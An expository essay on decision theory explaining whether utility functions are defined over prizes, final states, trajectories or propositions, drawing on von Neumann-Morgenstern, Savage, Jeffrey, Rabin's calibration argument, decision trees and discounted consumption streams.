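# What a utility function is defined over: outcomes, states and trajectories in decision theory

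## What is a utility function, and what can it be defined over?

In decision theory, a utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each member of some set, with larger numbers for the things an agent prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe what a person, a family or a firm wants, and to work out which choice serves those wants best when its results are uncertain. The set is called the function's domain, and its members are called outcomes. The mathematics leaves open what an outcome is. It may be a sum of money, the condition of the world at one moment, or a complete account of how events unfold over years. Two theorists can agree that an agent maximises utility and still expect different behaviour from it if they have different domains in mind.

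### From preferences to numbers

Modern treatments start with preferences and derive utilities from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent who prefers A to B considers A more desirable or more worthy of choice. Some economists treat a preference as only a disposition to choose. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. Strict preference, A ≻ B, means that A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. Indifference, A ∼ B, means that A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold.

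Suppose the agent can compare any two members of a finite set, and its comparisons are transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Then there is a function u such that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B. This is the simplest example of a representation theorem, a proof that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising some numerical function.

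Many utility functions can represent the same preferences. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the three drinks can have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, or of 100, 0 and −8. Wolfgang Schwarz uses this example in *Preference*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, to explain the view of Vilfredo Pareto and other early twentieth-century "ordinalists" that only the order of the numbers is meaningful.

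A ranking of outcomes is enough for choosing between certain outcomes, but comparing uncertain options by their average utility also requires the sizes of the differences between utilities to be meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Suppose staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it yields an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

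### Lotteries and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found the missing information in preferences about gambles. A lottery, in this literature, is a probability distribution over outcomes. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, a paper that writes the theory out for the proof checker Lean, defines it as a function p that gives each outcome x a probability p(x), none of them negative and all of them adding up to 1. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

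EU(p) = Σ p(x) · u(x)

Utilities can be derived from a person's preferences between lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Two of the numbers are a matter of convention, so we can set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. To find u(Bangkok), we offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and vary the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is ¾, then u(Bangkok) = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. A similar method works for a city the traveller prefers to Cardiff, such as Dubrovnik. If the traveller is indifferent between Cardiff for certain and an even chance of Dubrovnik or Amsterdam, then 1 = ½ × u(Dubrovnik) + ½ × 0, so u(Dubrovnik) = 2.

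The procedure looks circular, since it assumes that the traveller ranks lotteries by expected utility in order to discover the utilities. Schwarz's answer is that all measurement of hidden quantities works like this, and that the method can fail. Some patterns of preference yield no consistent set of numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which patterns do yield one. Write αp + (1−α)r for the mixture that gives lottery p with probability α and lottery r otherwise. Their theorem rests on four axioms about preferences between lotteries:

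- Completeness: for any lotteries p and q, either p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Independence: for any p, q and r, and any α above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which is better.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q, with both mixtures giving p and r some chance.

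Given a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences over all lotteries on that set satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of u. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018) give a machine-checked proof of both directions in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*. Schwarz lists a fifth axiom, that an agent is indifferent between a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries and the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. Li defines a lottery as a probability distribution, which makes these two lotteries the same object, so the fifth axiom holds automatically.

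The function u is unique except for its zero point and its unit. If u and u′ both represent the same preferences, then u′ = a·u + b for some constants a and b, with a positive. If we had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have been at 4, again three quarters of the way up. Temperature scales work the same way. 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" has no meaning across the two scales, but differences can still be compared. We therefore can't infer from utilities that one outcome is twice as good as another, or that one person gains more from a holiday than another does.

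Each of the axioms is open to dispute. Continuity implies that a person would risk death for ten dollars if the risk were small enough. Many people deny this, but the *Decision Theory* entry points out that the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence attracts the most criticism. The plausibility of completeness depends heavily on what the agent has to compare. It seems fair to expect a rational person to be able to rank two investment portfolios, but it is less clear that they must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

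### Candidate domains, from coarse to fine

So far, the outcomes have only been labels. Li's definitions need a non-empty finite set of them and a way to tell whether two are the same. EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*, a page in an online economics handbook, allows outcomes to be amounts of money, goods or events. Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, says that von Neumann and Morgenstern are "silent about the definition of prizes". Anyone who applies the theorem has to choose the domain, and there are four main candidates.

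The coarsest domain is a list of prizes, such as a car, some cash or a vacation in a game show. A prize of $100 leaves out the winner's total wealth afterwards, which could be $100 or $1,000,100. A final state includes that total, because it describes how things stand when the period under study ends, such as what the agent owns, where the agent is and who is alive, but it does not include the events that led there.

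A trajectory is the whole sequence of such conditions, together with the agent's actions if the model includes them. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) writes an infinite trajectory as (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), where s is the state at each step and a is the agent's action. Complete possible worlds are the most fine-grained of all, because they settle every question of fact, including those left out of every model of the agent's situation. The *Normative Theories* entry starts with a maximal set of such possibilities and treats each outcome as a subset of it. Outcomes can be as broad or as narrow as the theorist likes, provided that every possibility falls into exactly one.

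Under that construction, one domain is coarser than another when each of its members groups together several members of the other. A final state groups together all the trajectories that end in it, and a trajectory groups together all the possible worlds in which it happens. Any utility function over final states can be turned into one over trajectories by giving each trajectory the utility of its last state. Converting a utility function over trajectories into one over final states works only if trajectories with the same last state always have the same utility.

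A finer domain can therefore express every preference that a coarser one can, and more, but it requires the agent to make more comparisons. If an agent spends each day in one of two places, there are two possible final states however long the period is, but 1,024 trajectories over ten days and more than a billion over thirty. Completeness over trajectories requires the agent to be able to compare every pair of them, and every pair of lotteries over them.

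### Two senses of "state"

Two traditions use the word "state" for different things. Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". The agent does not choose the state and is uncertain which one is actual. These states are usually called states of nature. In the umbrella problem, the two states are rain and no rain. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Leaving the umbrella behind assigns "wet" to rain and "dry, with free hands" to no rain.

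In models of choice over time, "state" means how things stand at one moment. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of this kind, the agent observes the current state and picks an action, and together these determine the probability of each possible next state. Warren Powell remarks in *State variables* that the literature on these models often leaves the term undefined, as does the literature on reinforcement learning (learning from reward) that grew out of it. The closest thing to a definition that Powell quotes is that the state must include everything about the past that matters for the future.

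States of nature differ most sharply from states at a time in how much time they can cover. Savage's theory "makes no formal reference to time", and a single state of nature can cover any stretch of it. One of Savage's examples of something a person might be uncertain about is the noon temperature on the site of Chicago every day from the year 1 to the year 4000. In that example, one state of nature is a complete series of about 1.46 million temperatures, whereas a state at a time would be the temperature at a single noon. An agent's actions can also change a state at a time, but they don't affect the state of nature. The domain called "final states" above consists of states at a time, not states of nature.

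### Two days at home or at the sea

A small example shows why the choice of domain matters. An agent spends each of two days either at home (H) or at the sea (S). The four possible trajectories are HH, HS, SH and SS, with the first day written first. Going to a place and being there count as the same thing here, so the sequence of places also records the actions. The final state is the place where the agent spends the second day, H or S.

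One person cares only about where the second day is spent, and prefers the sea. Another values each day separately, at 1 for the sea and 0 for home, and adds the two values. A third, the variety-lover, wants one day of each, in either order.

| Trajectory | Cares only about the second day | Adds up the days | Variety-lover |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HS | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SH | 0 | 1 | 1 |
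| SS | 1 | 2 | 0 |

These are utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, so they also determine how each person ranks gambles. Consider a coin toss between HH and SS. The person who adds up the days values it at ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 and is indifferent between the toss and HS for certain. The other two both prefer HS. The variety-lover places no value on the toss, since either result means two days in the same place.

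Assigning 0 to H and 1 to S represents the first person's preferences on the coarse domain, and trajectories add nothing. No function on that domain can represent the variety-lover's preferences. Suppose some function v over final states did. HS and SS both end at the sea, so both would get the number v(S), and the variety-lover would have to be indifferent between them. But the variety-lover strictly prefers HS. Changing the scale of v cannot help, because the coarse domain treats both trajectories as "S for certain", and S cannot be strictly better than itself.

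The variety-lover ranks any lottery over trajectories by the probability that it gives one day of each, and this ranking satisfies all four axioms.

The person who adds up the days also distinguishes HS from SS, so final states aren't enough to determine that person's utilities either. But those utilities are sums of numbers attached to single days. Whether some other set of daily numbers could add up to the utilities in the variety-lover's column is a separate question from whether final states are enough.

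A utility function over final states can represent the variety-lover's preferences if each final state also includes where they spent the previous day. S then becomes two states, "at the sea after a day at home" and "at the sea after a day at the sea", and H splits in the same way. This works because each of the four new states describes one of the four trajectories.

Over longer periods, a partial record of a trajectory can be enough to evaluate it. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, observes that the current state may contain everything an agent needs to predict what can happen next, but not everything it needs to evaluate it. Haskell then looks for the smallest addition to the state that supplies the missing information, by merging any two histories that share the same current state and that the agent would value equally under every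 common continuation. For example, someone who has thirty days to divide between two places, and wants to spend at least one day in each, needs to record only where they are now and whether they have visited the other place. This record has four possible values, while there are more than a billion possible trajectories.

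## What do the founding theories and textbooks mean by an outcome?

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem works equally well with prizes, final states or trajectories as its outcomes, so we have to look at decision theorists' definitions and examples to find out which they have in mind. Their definitions are much broader than their examples.

### Events and prizes in von Neumann and Morgenstern

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern describe a person who can compare any two "imagined events". An even-odds combination of two events is the prospect of one or the other happening, each with probability ½. The two events must exclude each other, so the person never gets both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treat preferences between events at different future dates as an unnecessary complication, and suggest placing all events at one standard moment in the near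 future.

That suggestion is the closest they come to restricting outcomes to states at a single time. They make it for convenience, in the informal discussion, and leave it out of the axioms. The axioms concern a set of unspecified "entities", a preference relation on the set, and an operation that mixes two entities in given proportions. An entity can therefore be a week's events as well as a cup of tea.

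Modern presentations divide this set into outcomes and lotteries over outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the outcomes of a lottery its "prizes", and its main examples are holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. A holiday includes a journey, days away and a return, so it isn't a state at a single time. In the theorem, "Cardiff" is still a single label, and a traveller who cares about the order of the days would need several labels.

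### Savage's consequences

Savage calls an outcome a "consequence", which *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) defines as "anything that may happen to the person". His examples include money, life, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. He also suggests calling consequences "states of the person", to distinguish them from states of the world. His best-known example shows that a consequence is not limited to describing someone at a single moment, although the phrase could suggest that it is.

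Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you offer to finish making the omelet. A sixth egg, which might be rotten, must either go into the omelet or be wasted. You have three acts to choose from, and there are two states of nature, one in which the sixth egg is good and one in which it is rotten.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, and five good eggs wasted |
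| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, and one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

The bottom row contains two different consequences, although you eat the same breakfast in both. They differ in whether the egg you threw away was good, which is a fact about what happened earlier. Savage includes it because you might care about it.

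Savage defines an act as a function from states of nature to consequences, so two acts with the same consequence in every state are the same act. If you care how you bring something about, the consequences therefore have to include how you did it. The formal theory contains even less detail than Savage's prose about what consequences are. *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics* (Mayo-Wilson, 2014) introduces them only as "a set called consequences".

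Savage defines preferences between consequences in terms of preferences between acts. You prefer consequence c to consequence d if you prefer the act that gives c in every state of nature to the act that gives d in every state. (Such constant acts can be hard to make sense of, which matters for his representation theorem.) His third axiom requires this preference to stay the same whatever you learn about the state of nature, unless you learn that an event you regard as virtually impossible has occurred.

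The third axiom can require us to describe consequences more finely. Suppose you would rather swim than read if the afternoon is warm, and rather read than swim if it is cold. If the consequences are only "swimming" and "reading", your preferences violate the axiom. They satisfy it if the consequences are "swimming in the warm", "swimming in the cold" and so on. The definition allows any set of consequences, but a particular agent's preferences can make some sets unworkable.

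After proving that utilities exist, Savage treats a consequence as "adequately characterized by its utility" and replaces consequences with real numbers for the rest of the book. This does no harm to the mathematics, but a reader who starts there will find acts that yield quantities of utility, with no indication of what those utilities were assigned to.

### Small worlds

If the omelet is spoiled, the cook faces further decisions, such as what to have for breakfast instead. Savage includes these by splitting one act, breaking the egg into the bowl, into several more detailed ones, such as breaking it into the bowl and having toast if it is rotten. This turns what we normally think of as a chain of decisions into the choice of one plan. At the limit, a person makes a single decision about how to live from now on in every possible circumstance. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical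 demand, because nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess in this way.

He therefore needs an account of the smaller problems that people actually solve. In his example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The obvious analysis treats the sedan, the convertible and the thousand dollars as three certain outcomes. But owning the convertible is really a gamble on several uncertain events. The convertible is more fragile, and is worth having only if Jones gets the long vacation somewhere warm that he hopes for. He would not want either car if he expected an illness in the family to use up his savings, and he would be keener to buy one if he expected high inflation.

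Savage calls the simplified problem a small world and the complete one the grand world. A state of the small world is a set of grand-world states, because it ignores some of the differences between them. He also defines outcomes in the small world in terms of the grand world: "A small-world consequence is a grand-world act." The convertible, for example, is a function that assigns a complete consequence to each grand-world state, and its utility in the small world is the expected utility of that act.

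A prize also gives its winner new choices, such as what to buy with a cash prize. Savage simplifies by letting the best available act stand for the whole set of acts. We can do the same for the variety-lover, who wants one day at home and one at the sea. If we treat "the first day at the sea" as an outcome, it has utility 1, because the variety-lover can go home for the second day. If a rail strike makes it impossible to leave, the same outcome has utility 0. The strike changes only the opportunities that follow the outcome, not the variety-lover's preferences over trajectories.

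Savage was concerned about how this simplification affects probabilities. Suppose an event B, that Jones is sent to work somewhere sunny, has probability ½. The convertible has utility 10 for Jones if B happens and 2 if it doesn't, and having no car has utility 0 either way. In the small world, the convertible has utility ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. Suppose we offer Jones a ticket that wins the convertible if B happens and nothing otherwise. Its true expected utility is ½ × 10 = 5. An observer who treats the convertible as a fixed prize with utility 6 will conclude that Jones gives B a probability of 5/6, since 5/6 × 6 = 5. A ticket that wins the convertible only if B doesn't happen has expected utility ½ × 2 = 1, so the observer will conclude that Jones gives that a probability of 1/6. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the observer can't detect the mistake from Jones's bets.

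Savage calls a small world like this a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies all his axioms. (A full example needs infinitely many states, but two are enough for the arithmetic.) He proves that a pseudo-microcosm's utilities are always the correct averages, but its probabilities are correct only if the difference in value between any two prizes is on average the same whichever small-world event occurs. Numbers drawn from a drum normally meet this condition, because a car isn't worth more to you when the winning ticket is number 17. Savage thinks the risk of being misled is remote, but he admits that he can't find a practical test for it, because checking the condition in general means working out the grand world.

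Whether something counts as an outcome therefore depends on where the modeller stops the analysis. The convertible is an outcome for someone analysing a raffle, but an uncertain act for someone analysing Jones's next five years. Savage concedes that a true consequence is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated". He gives no general rule for choosing small worlds, and thinks the choice may be a matter of judgment and experience.

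### Lotteries as consequences

Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a simpler route to subjective probability in 1963. *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) describes their method as using known probabilities as a yardstick for unknown ones. An uncertain event, such as which horse wins a race, determines which roulette wheel you play. The wheel then pays out a prize at known odds. Anscombe and Aumann call the first stage a horse lottery and the second a roulette lottery.

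For example, an act might give you a 50 percent chance of $100 if the first horse wins and a 20 percent chance if the second does. The state of nature, here the winning horse, determines only your chance of getting the $100. The HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* says that "a consequence is no longer a particular x" but a probability distribution over such x's. So an outcome in this theory could be either the lottery that follows a state of nature or the prize that follows the lottery.

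The wheel's known odds make it easy to define a person's probability for a horse. Consider a bet that gives the best prize if the first horse wins and the worst prize otherwise. If the person is indifferent between that bet and a wheel that gives the best prize with probability 0.3 and the worst prize otherwise, their probability for the first horse is 0.3. Anscombe and Aumann assume the person has von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences both over wheels that give prizes and over wheels that give horse lotteries. Two further axioms connect these preferences, one of which makes the person indifferent to whether the wheel is spun before or after the race.

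In most articles today, decision theorists use a version that Peter Fishburn published in 1970. An act is a function f from states of nature to a set X, and the agent prefers acts with a higher expected value of u(f(s)), where s is the state of nature. X can be any set whose members can be mixed in any proportion, such as the lotteries over some collection of prizes. When X is a set of lotteries, u is defined over lotteries, though its value for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its values for the prizes. The theory requires no other structure, so the prizes could be sums of money or lifetimes.

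### Jeffrey's propositions

Richard Jeffrey's theory has no separate set of outcomes. In *Frameworks for preference*, Jeffrey (1974) asks what sort of things p and q are when someone prefers p to q. Savage's answer was that they are functions from states of nature to consequences. Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker answered, "Prospects are propositions". A proposition is, more or less, a set of possible states of nature, where nature includes the agent and what the agent does. The agent's act is then one of the facts that make up a state of nature, and Jeffrey calls Savage's set of consequences "extraneous".

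Jeffrey set out the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which has a section on preference between news items and one called "Acts as Propositions". To choose an act is to make a proposition true. But you can also prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one, even though you know you can't influence the weather. In a survey of expected utility theories, Fishburn calls Jeffrey's and Bolker's theories "mono-set" because they define utilities and probabilities on the same entities.

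Jeffrey uses the word "desirability" for the value of a proposition. In a later chapter called *Decision*, he defines it as the average utility of the possible worlds in which the proposition is true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true:

des A = E(u | A)

Suppose you could gain $1,000 either by work or by theft. Worlds in which you work for the money have utility 10, and worlds in which you steal it have utility 2. If you think there is a ¾ chance that you work for the money, given that you gain it, then the desirability of the proposition that you gain $1,000 is ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 = 8. If you come to think the chance is only ¼, the desirability falls to ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 = 4, although the utility of each world stays the same.

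Jeffrey himself uses the contrast between work and theft to explain what he takes von Neumann and Morgenstern to assume, which is that the utility of a state of nature must be the same whichever option you choose. That seems false if you care how you make your money. To fix this, Jeffrey divides each state in which you gain the money into one in which you earn it and one in which you steal it. How you get the money then becomes part of what has utility, just as the wasted egg does in Savage's table.

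In Jeffrey's theory, which defines desirability over propositions, an agent can assign values to both coarse and fine descriptions. "You gain $1,000" and "you gain $1,000 by working" both have desirabilities, though the second entails the first. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, outcomes of the same lottery must be mutually exclusive, so the modeller has to pick one level of description. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require this choice, but it makes the desirability of most propositions depend on the agent's probabilities.

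### Textbook examples

Textbooks usually define outcomes as loosely as the founders do. Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green's *Microeconomic Theory* (1995), a standard graduate text, begins with a set of all possible outcomes and gives consumption bundles and sums of money as examples. A consumption bundle is a list of quantities, such as three loaves of bread and two litres of milk. Economists often give each good a date, so that bread today and bread tomorrow are separate entries, and a bundle can describe everything a person consumes over a lifetime.

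In philosophy, Schwarz's lecture notes distinguish the definition from the examples more carefully. To explain von Neumann's method in the chapter *Preference*, Schwarz imagines an agent who wants only certain "rewards", "which may be lumps of money or commodity bundles or pleasant sensations". He says he does this partly to avoid problems that come up later. The general theory assigns utilities to what he calls concerns. A concern settles every question that matters to the agent and can leave the rest open.

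On Schwarz's definition, the outcomes in the domain are only as detailed as the agent's preferences require. "At the sea on the second day" is a concern for someone who cares only about where they spend the second of two days, but not for the variety-lover, because it leaves the first day open. We therefore have to know something about the agent's preferences before we can list the outcomes.

None of these definitions restricts outcomes to final states. The theory requires only a set of mutually exclusive alternatives. People probably picture outcomes as final states because of the usual examples, in which a prize is what you have when the gamble is over, and a diagram of the gamble normally shows a sum of money at the end of each branch.

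### Is the domain wealth or changes in wealth?

Economists have long disputed whether the outcomes of a gamble for money are the sums won and lost or the resulting levels of wealth. Daniel Bernoulli took the second view in the eighteenth century. He proposed that people value gambles by the average utility of their resulting wealth, and that utility grows roughly as the logarithm of wealth, so an extra dollar matters less to someone who is richer. Savage admired the idea but didn't accept the logarithm for very large changes in wealth, because it implies that someone with a million dollars would be indifferent between keeping it and a coin toss that left them with either ten thousand dollars or a hundred million.

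Small changes are a problem for Bernoulli's view as well. Savage notes that if utility changes smoothly with wealth, then for gambles that are small compared with present wealth f₀ it is nearly a straight line:

U(f) ≈ U(f₀) + (f − f₀) · U′(f₀)

Someone with such a utility function should therefore accept almost any small bet that makes money on average. For example, a person with logarithmic utility and wealth w should accept an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 if (w + 110)(w − 100) is greater than w², which holds whenever w is more than $1,100. Yet many people with far more than that would turn the bet down.

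In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that trying to solve the problem with a more sharply curved utility function leads to absurd results. Suppose that a person's utility depends only on final wealth, that an extra dollar never adds more utility than the one before it, and that the person would refuse the $100/$110 bet at every level of wealth. Then they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, including a billion dollars.

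The proof uses only simple arithmetic. Let r be the utility the person would lose if their wealth fell $100 below its present level.

Take the gains first. Since the person refuses the bet now, another $110 must add less than r. Since they would also refuse it if they were $110 richer, the second $110 must add less than the $100 immediately below it. Those $100 are the top part of the first $110, so they account for at most 10/11 of its utility, and the second $110 adds less than (10/11)r. The third adds less than (10/11)²r, and so on. However much the person wins, the total gain in utility is less than

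r × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r.

Losses grow in the opposite direction. At each step down, losing the next $100 must cost more utility than the $110 immediately above it. That $110 consists of the $100 lost in the previous step and the bottom $10 of the $100 lost in the step before that. Each $100 lost therefore costs at least 1.1 times as much as the $100 lost two steps earlier. The first two steps cost at least r each, so a loss of $1,000 costs at least

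2r × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2r.

Since 12.2r is more than 11r, no prize is large enough to make up for an equal chance of losing $1,000.

The argument only requires knowing what a person would do over a fairly narrow range of wealth, not at every level. By the same reasoning, someone with $290,000 who would refuse the small bet at any wealth between $289,000 and $300,000 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $700,000. It's hard to believe that people who dislike the small bet would start accepting it if their wealth rose or fell by a few thousand dollars.

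Rabin concluded that expected utility theory can't correctly explain why people avoid modest risks. Rubinstein, and later James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2006), replied that his argument applies only when a single utility function is defined over final wealth. The proof needs this assumption because it compares the same dollars of wealth from different starting points, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't include it. If the outcomes are changes in wealth, which Cox and Sadiraj call income, a person can refuse the small bet at every level of wealth and still behave sensibly with larger ones.

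Suppose a gain of x dollars has utility x and a loss of x dollars has utility −1.2x. The $100/$110 bet has an expected utility of ½ × 110 − ½ × 120 = −5, so the person refuses it however rich they are. An even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,250 has an expected utility of ½ × 1,250 − ½ × 1,200 = 25, so they accept it. This person satisfies all four axioms for lotteries over changes in wealth.

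Cox and Sadiraj also point out that Rabin's style of argument applies beyond expected utility of wealth. If someone would refuse the small bet on top of every prize, for example preferring $5,000 for certain to an even chance of $4,900 or $5,110, then the same calculation works for prizes too. Any theory in which the value of money payoffs flattens out as they grow, including rivals of expected utility, has this problem. We would need experiments to find out whether people really are that cautious about every prize.

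I think Rubinstein, Cox and Sadiraj are right about the logic, but changing the domain has a drawback. Suppose the person with the utilities above has $10,000. They refuse the $100/$110 bet, so they prefer keeping $10,000 to an even chance of $9,900 or $10,110. Now suppose we first take $100 from them, let them get used to it, and then offer them either $100 for certain or an even chance of $0 or $210. The gamble has an expected utility of 105, so they take it, even though both choices offer the same options in terms of final wealth. An economist who uses changes in wealth as outcomes therefore has to specify the level of wealth from which the person measures those changes, which isn't necessary if the outcomes are levels of wealth.

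Cox and Sadiraj consider a third domain, in which an outcome is a pair of initial wealth and income. A utility function over such pairs can depend only on the sum of the two amounts, which gives Bernoulli's theory, only on income, or on both in some more complicated way. Ending with $10,000 after losing $100 is then a different outcome from ending with $10,000 after gaining $100. Each pair contains the person's starting wealth and the change that followed, so it is a trajectory with a single step.

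## Why do models of sequential choice treat whole trajectories as outcomes?

When an agent makes several choices in a row, decision theorists usually assign utilities to whole sequences of events, not just to the final situation. They do this partly because people care about what happens along the way, and partly because they represent such problems as decision trees, where only one path leads to each endpoint, so a utility assigned to an endpoint is also assigned to the path.

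### Trees and graphs

A decision tree starts at a single point and splits at every choice or chance event. The branches never rejoin, so each later point has exactly one point immediately before it, and we can trace any end point back to the start in only one way. This is the tree for an agent who spends each of two days at home or at the sea:

```
start ─┬─ home ─┬─ home   (HH)
       │        └─ sea    (HS)
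       └─ sea ──┬─ home   (SH)
                └─ sea    (SS)
```

The agent finishes at the sea at two of the four end points, which are separate because they follow different first days. Anyone who assigns a utility to each end point therefore also assigns one to each trajectory, intentionally or not.

We can also draw the problem as a graph, with one point for each place on each day:

```
       ┌─ home ─────── home
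       │        ╲   ╱
start ─┤          ╳
       │        ╱   ╲
       └─ sea  ─────── sea
```

Now two paths lead to each end point, so the four trajectories share only two utilities. HS and SS end at the same point and must get the same utility, so these utilities cannot represent the variety-lover's preference for HS over SS.

To turn the graph into the tree, we draw a separate copy of each point for every path that leads to it. We can always do this, so a theorist's use of a tree is no evidence that the agent cares about the past. Someone who cares only about the second day has the same utility for HS and SS, and someone who also cares about the first day can have different utilities for them. If we assigned utilities to the end points of the graph instead, we would be assuming that the path to each point doesn't matter to the agent.

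*Trees and Extensive Forms* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2005) describes the correspondence between end points and paths for trees of any size. It represents each point as the set of complete paths, or plays, that pass through it. In the two-day tree, the start is {HH, HS, SH, SS}, the point after a first day at the sea is {SH, SS}, and the end of the lowest branch is {SS}. For any two of these sets in a tree, either they have no members in common or one contains the other. The graph breaks this rule because "at the sea on the first day" is {SH, SS} and "at the sea on the second day" is {HS, SS}. These sets share SS, but neither contains the other.

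Even in a decision tree, a policy may fail to produce any outcome. Suppose time is continuous and an agent's policy is to start at home and, at each later instant, to be at the sea if it has been at home at every earlier instant, and at home otherwise. No trajectory follows this policy. If the agent is ever at the sea, it must have been at home at every earlier instant, but then the policy required it to be at the sea at some of those instants. If it is never at the sea, it has always been at home, so the policy required it to be at the sea. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that decision problems in continuous time can have well-defined trees and still allow policies like this, which an agent cannot evaluate.

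### Terminal histories in game theory

In game theory, an "extensive game" is one in which the order of moves matters. Osborne's *An introduction to game theory* (2004) lists four components: the players, the terminal histories, a function that specifies who moves at each point, and the players' preferences. A terminal history is a sequence of actions from the first move of the game to the last.

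Some games also include chance moves, such as rolls of a die. Once every player in such a game has a strategy, the outcome is a probability distribution over terminal histories. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a chapter of Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's 1994 textbook, gives each player a preference relation over lotteries on terminal histories. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework with terminal histories as the prizes.

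A more recent textbook chapter, *Multistage Games with Complete Information* (2026), has an example with two players, Ann and Bob. Ann first either stays out, which ends the game, or goes in. If she goes in, she and Bob each choose one of two actions at the same time. Each of the five possible plays, one in which Ann stays out and four in which she goes in, has its own pair of payoffs.

In longer games, we may learn very little about the result from the final move. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a chain store with branches in several cities, each with one potential competitor. In each city, the competitor either stays out or enters, and if it enters, the store either cooperates or fights. With 20 cities there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, terminal histories. The store's payoff is the sum of its payoffs in all the cities, so we can't work it out from the last city alone.

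Theorists start with terminal histories and then decide which to treat as equivalent, often ignoring most of the differences between them. Perea (2025) notes in *Consequentialism in dynamic games* that many applications assume players care only about the money they receive, in which case we can merge all the histories that pay the same. A chess player might likewise class every possible game as a win, a draw or a loss.

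### Consumption streams in economics

Economists who study saving and investment usually assign utilities to streams of consumption. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) considered a person's utility for an endless consumption programme, with an amount x₁ in the first period, x₂ in the second, and so on. Because the programme never ends, it has no final state to evaluate.

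In the most widely used model, the utility of the whole programme is

u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …

Here u is the utility of one period's consumption, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later periods less weight. Only some preferences over programmes can be represented by a sum of this kind.

If outcomes are infinite consumption streams, we must still decide which streams to include. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, point out that Koopmans never specified the domain. Suppose that u(x) = x, the discount factor ρ is 0.9, and consumption starts at 1. If consumption grows by 5 percent each period, each term of the discounted sum is 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 times the one before, and the total is about 18.2. If it grows by 20 percent, each term is 1.08 times the one before, and the total is infinite. Adding a unit of consumption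 in the first period leaves the total infinite, so the formula can't rank the improved stream above the original.

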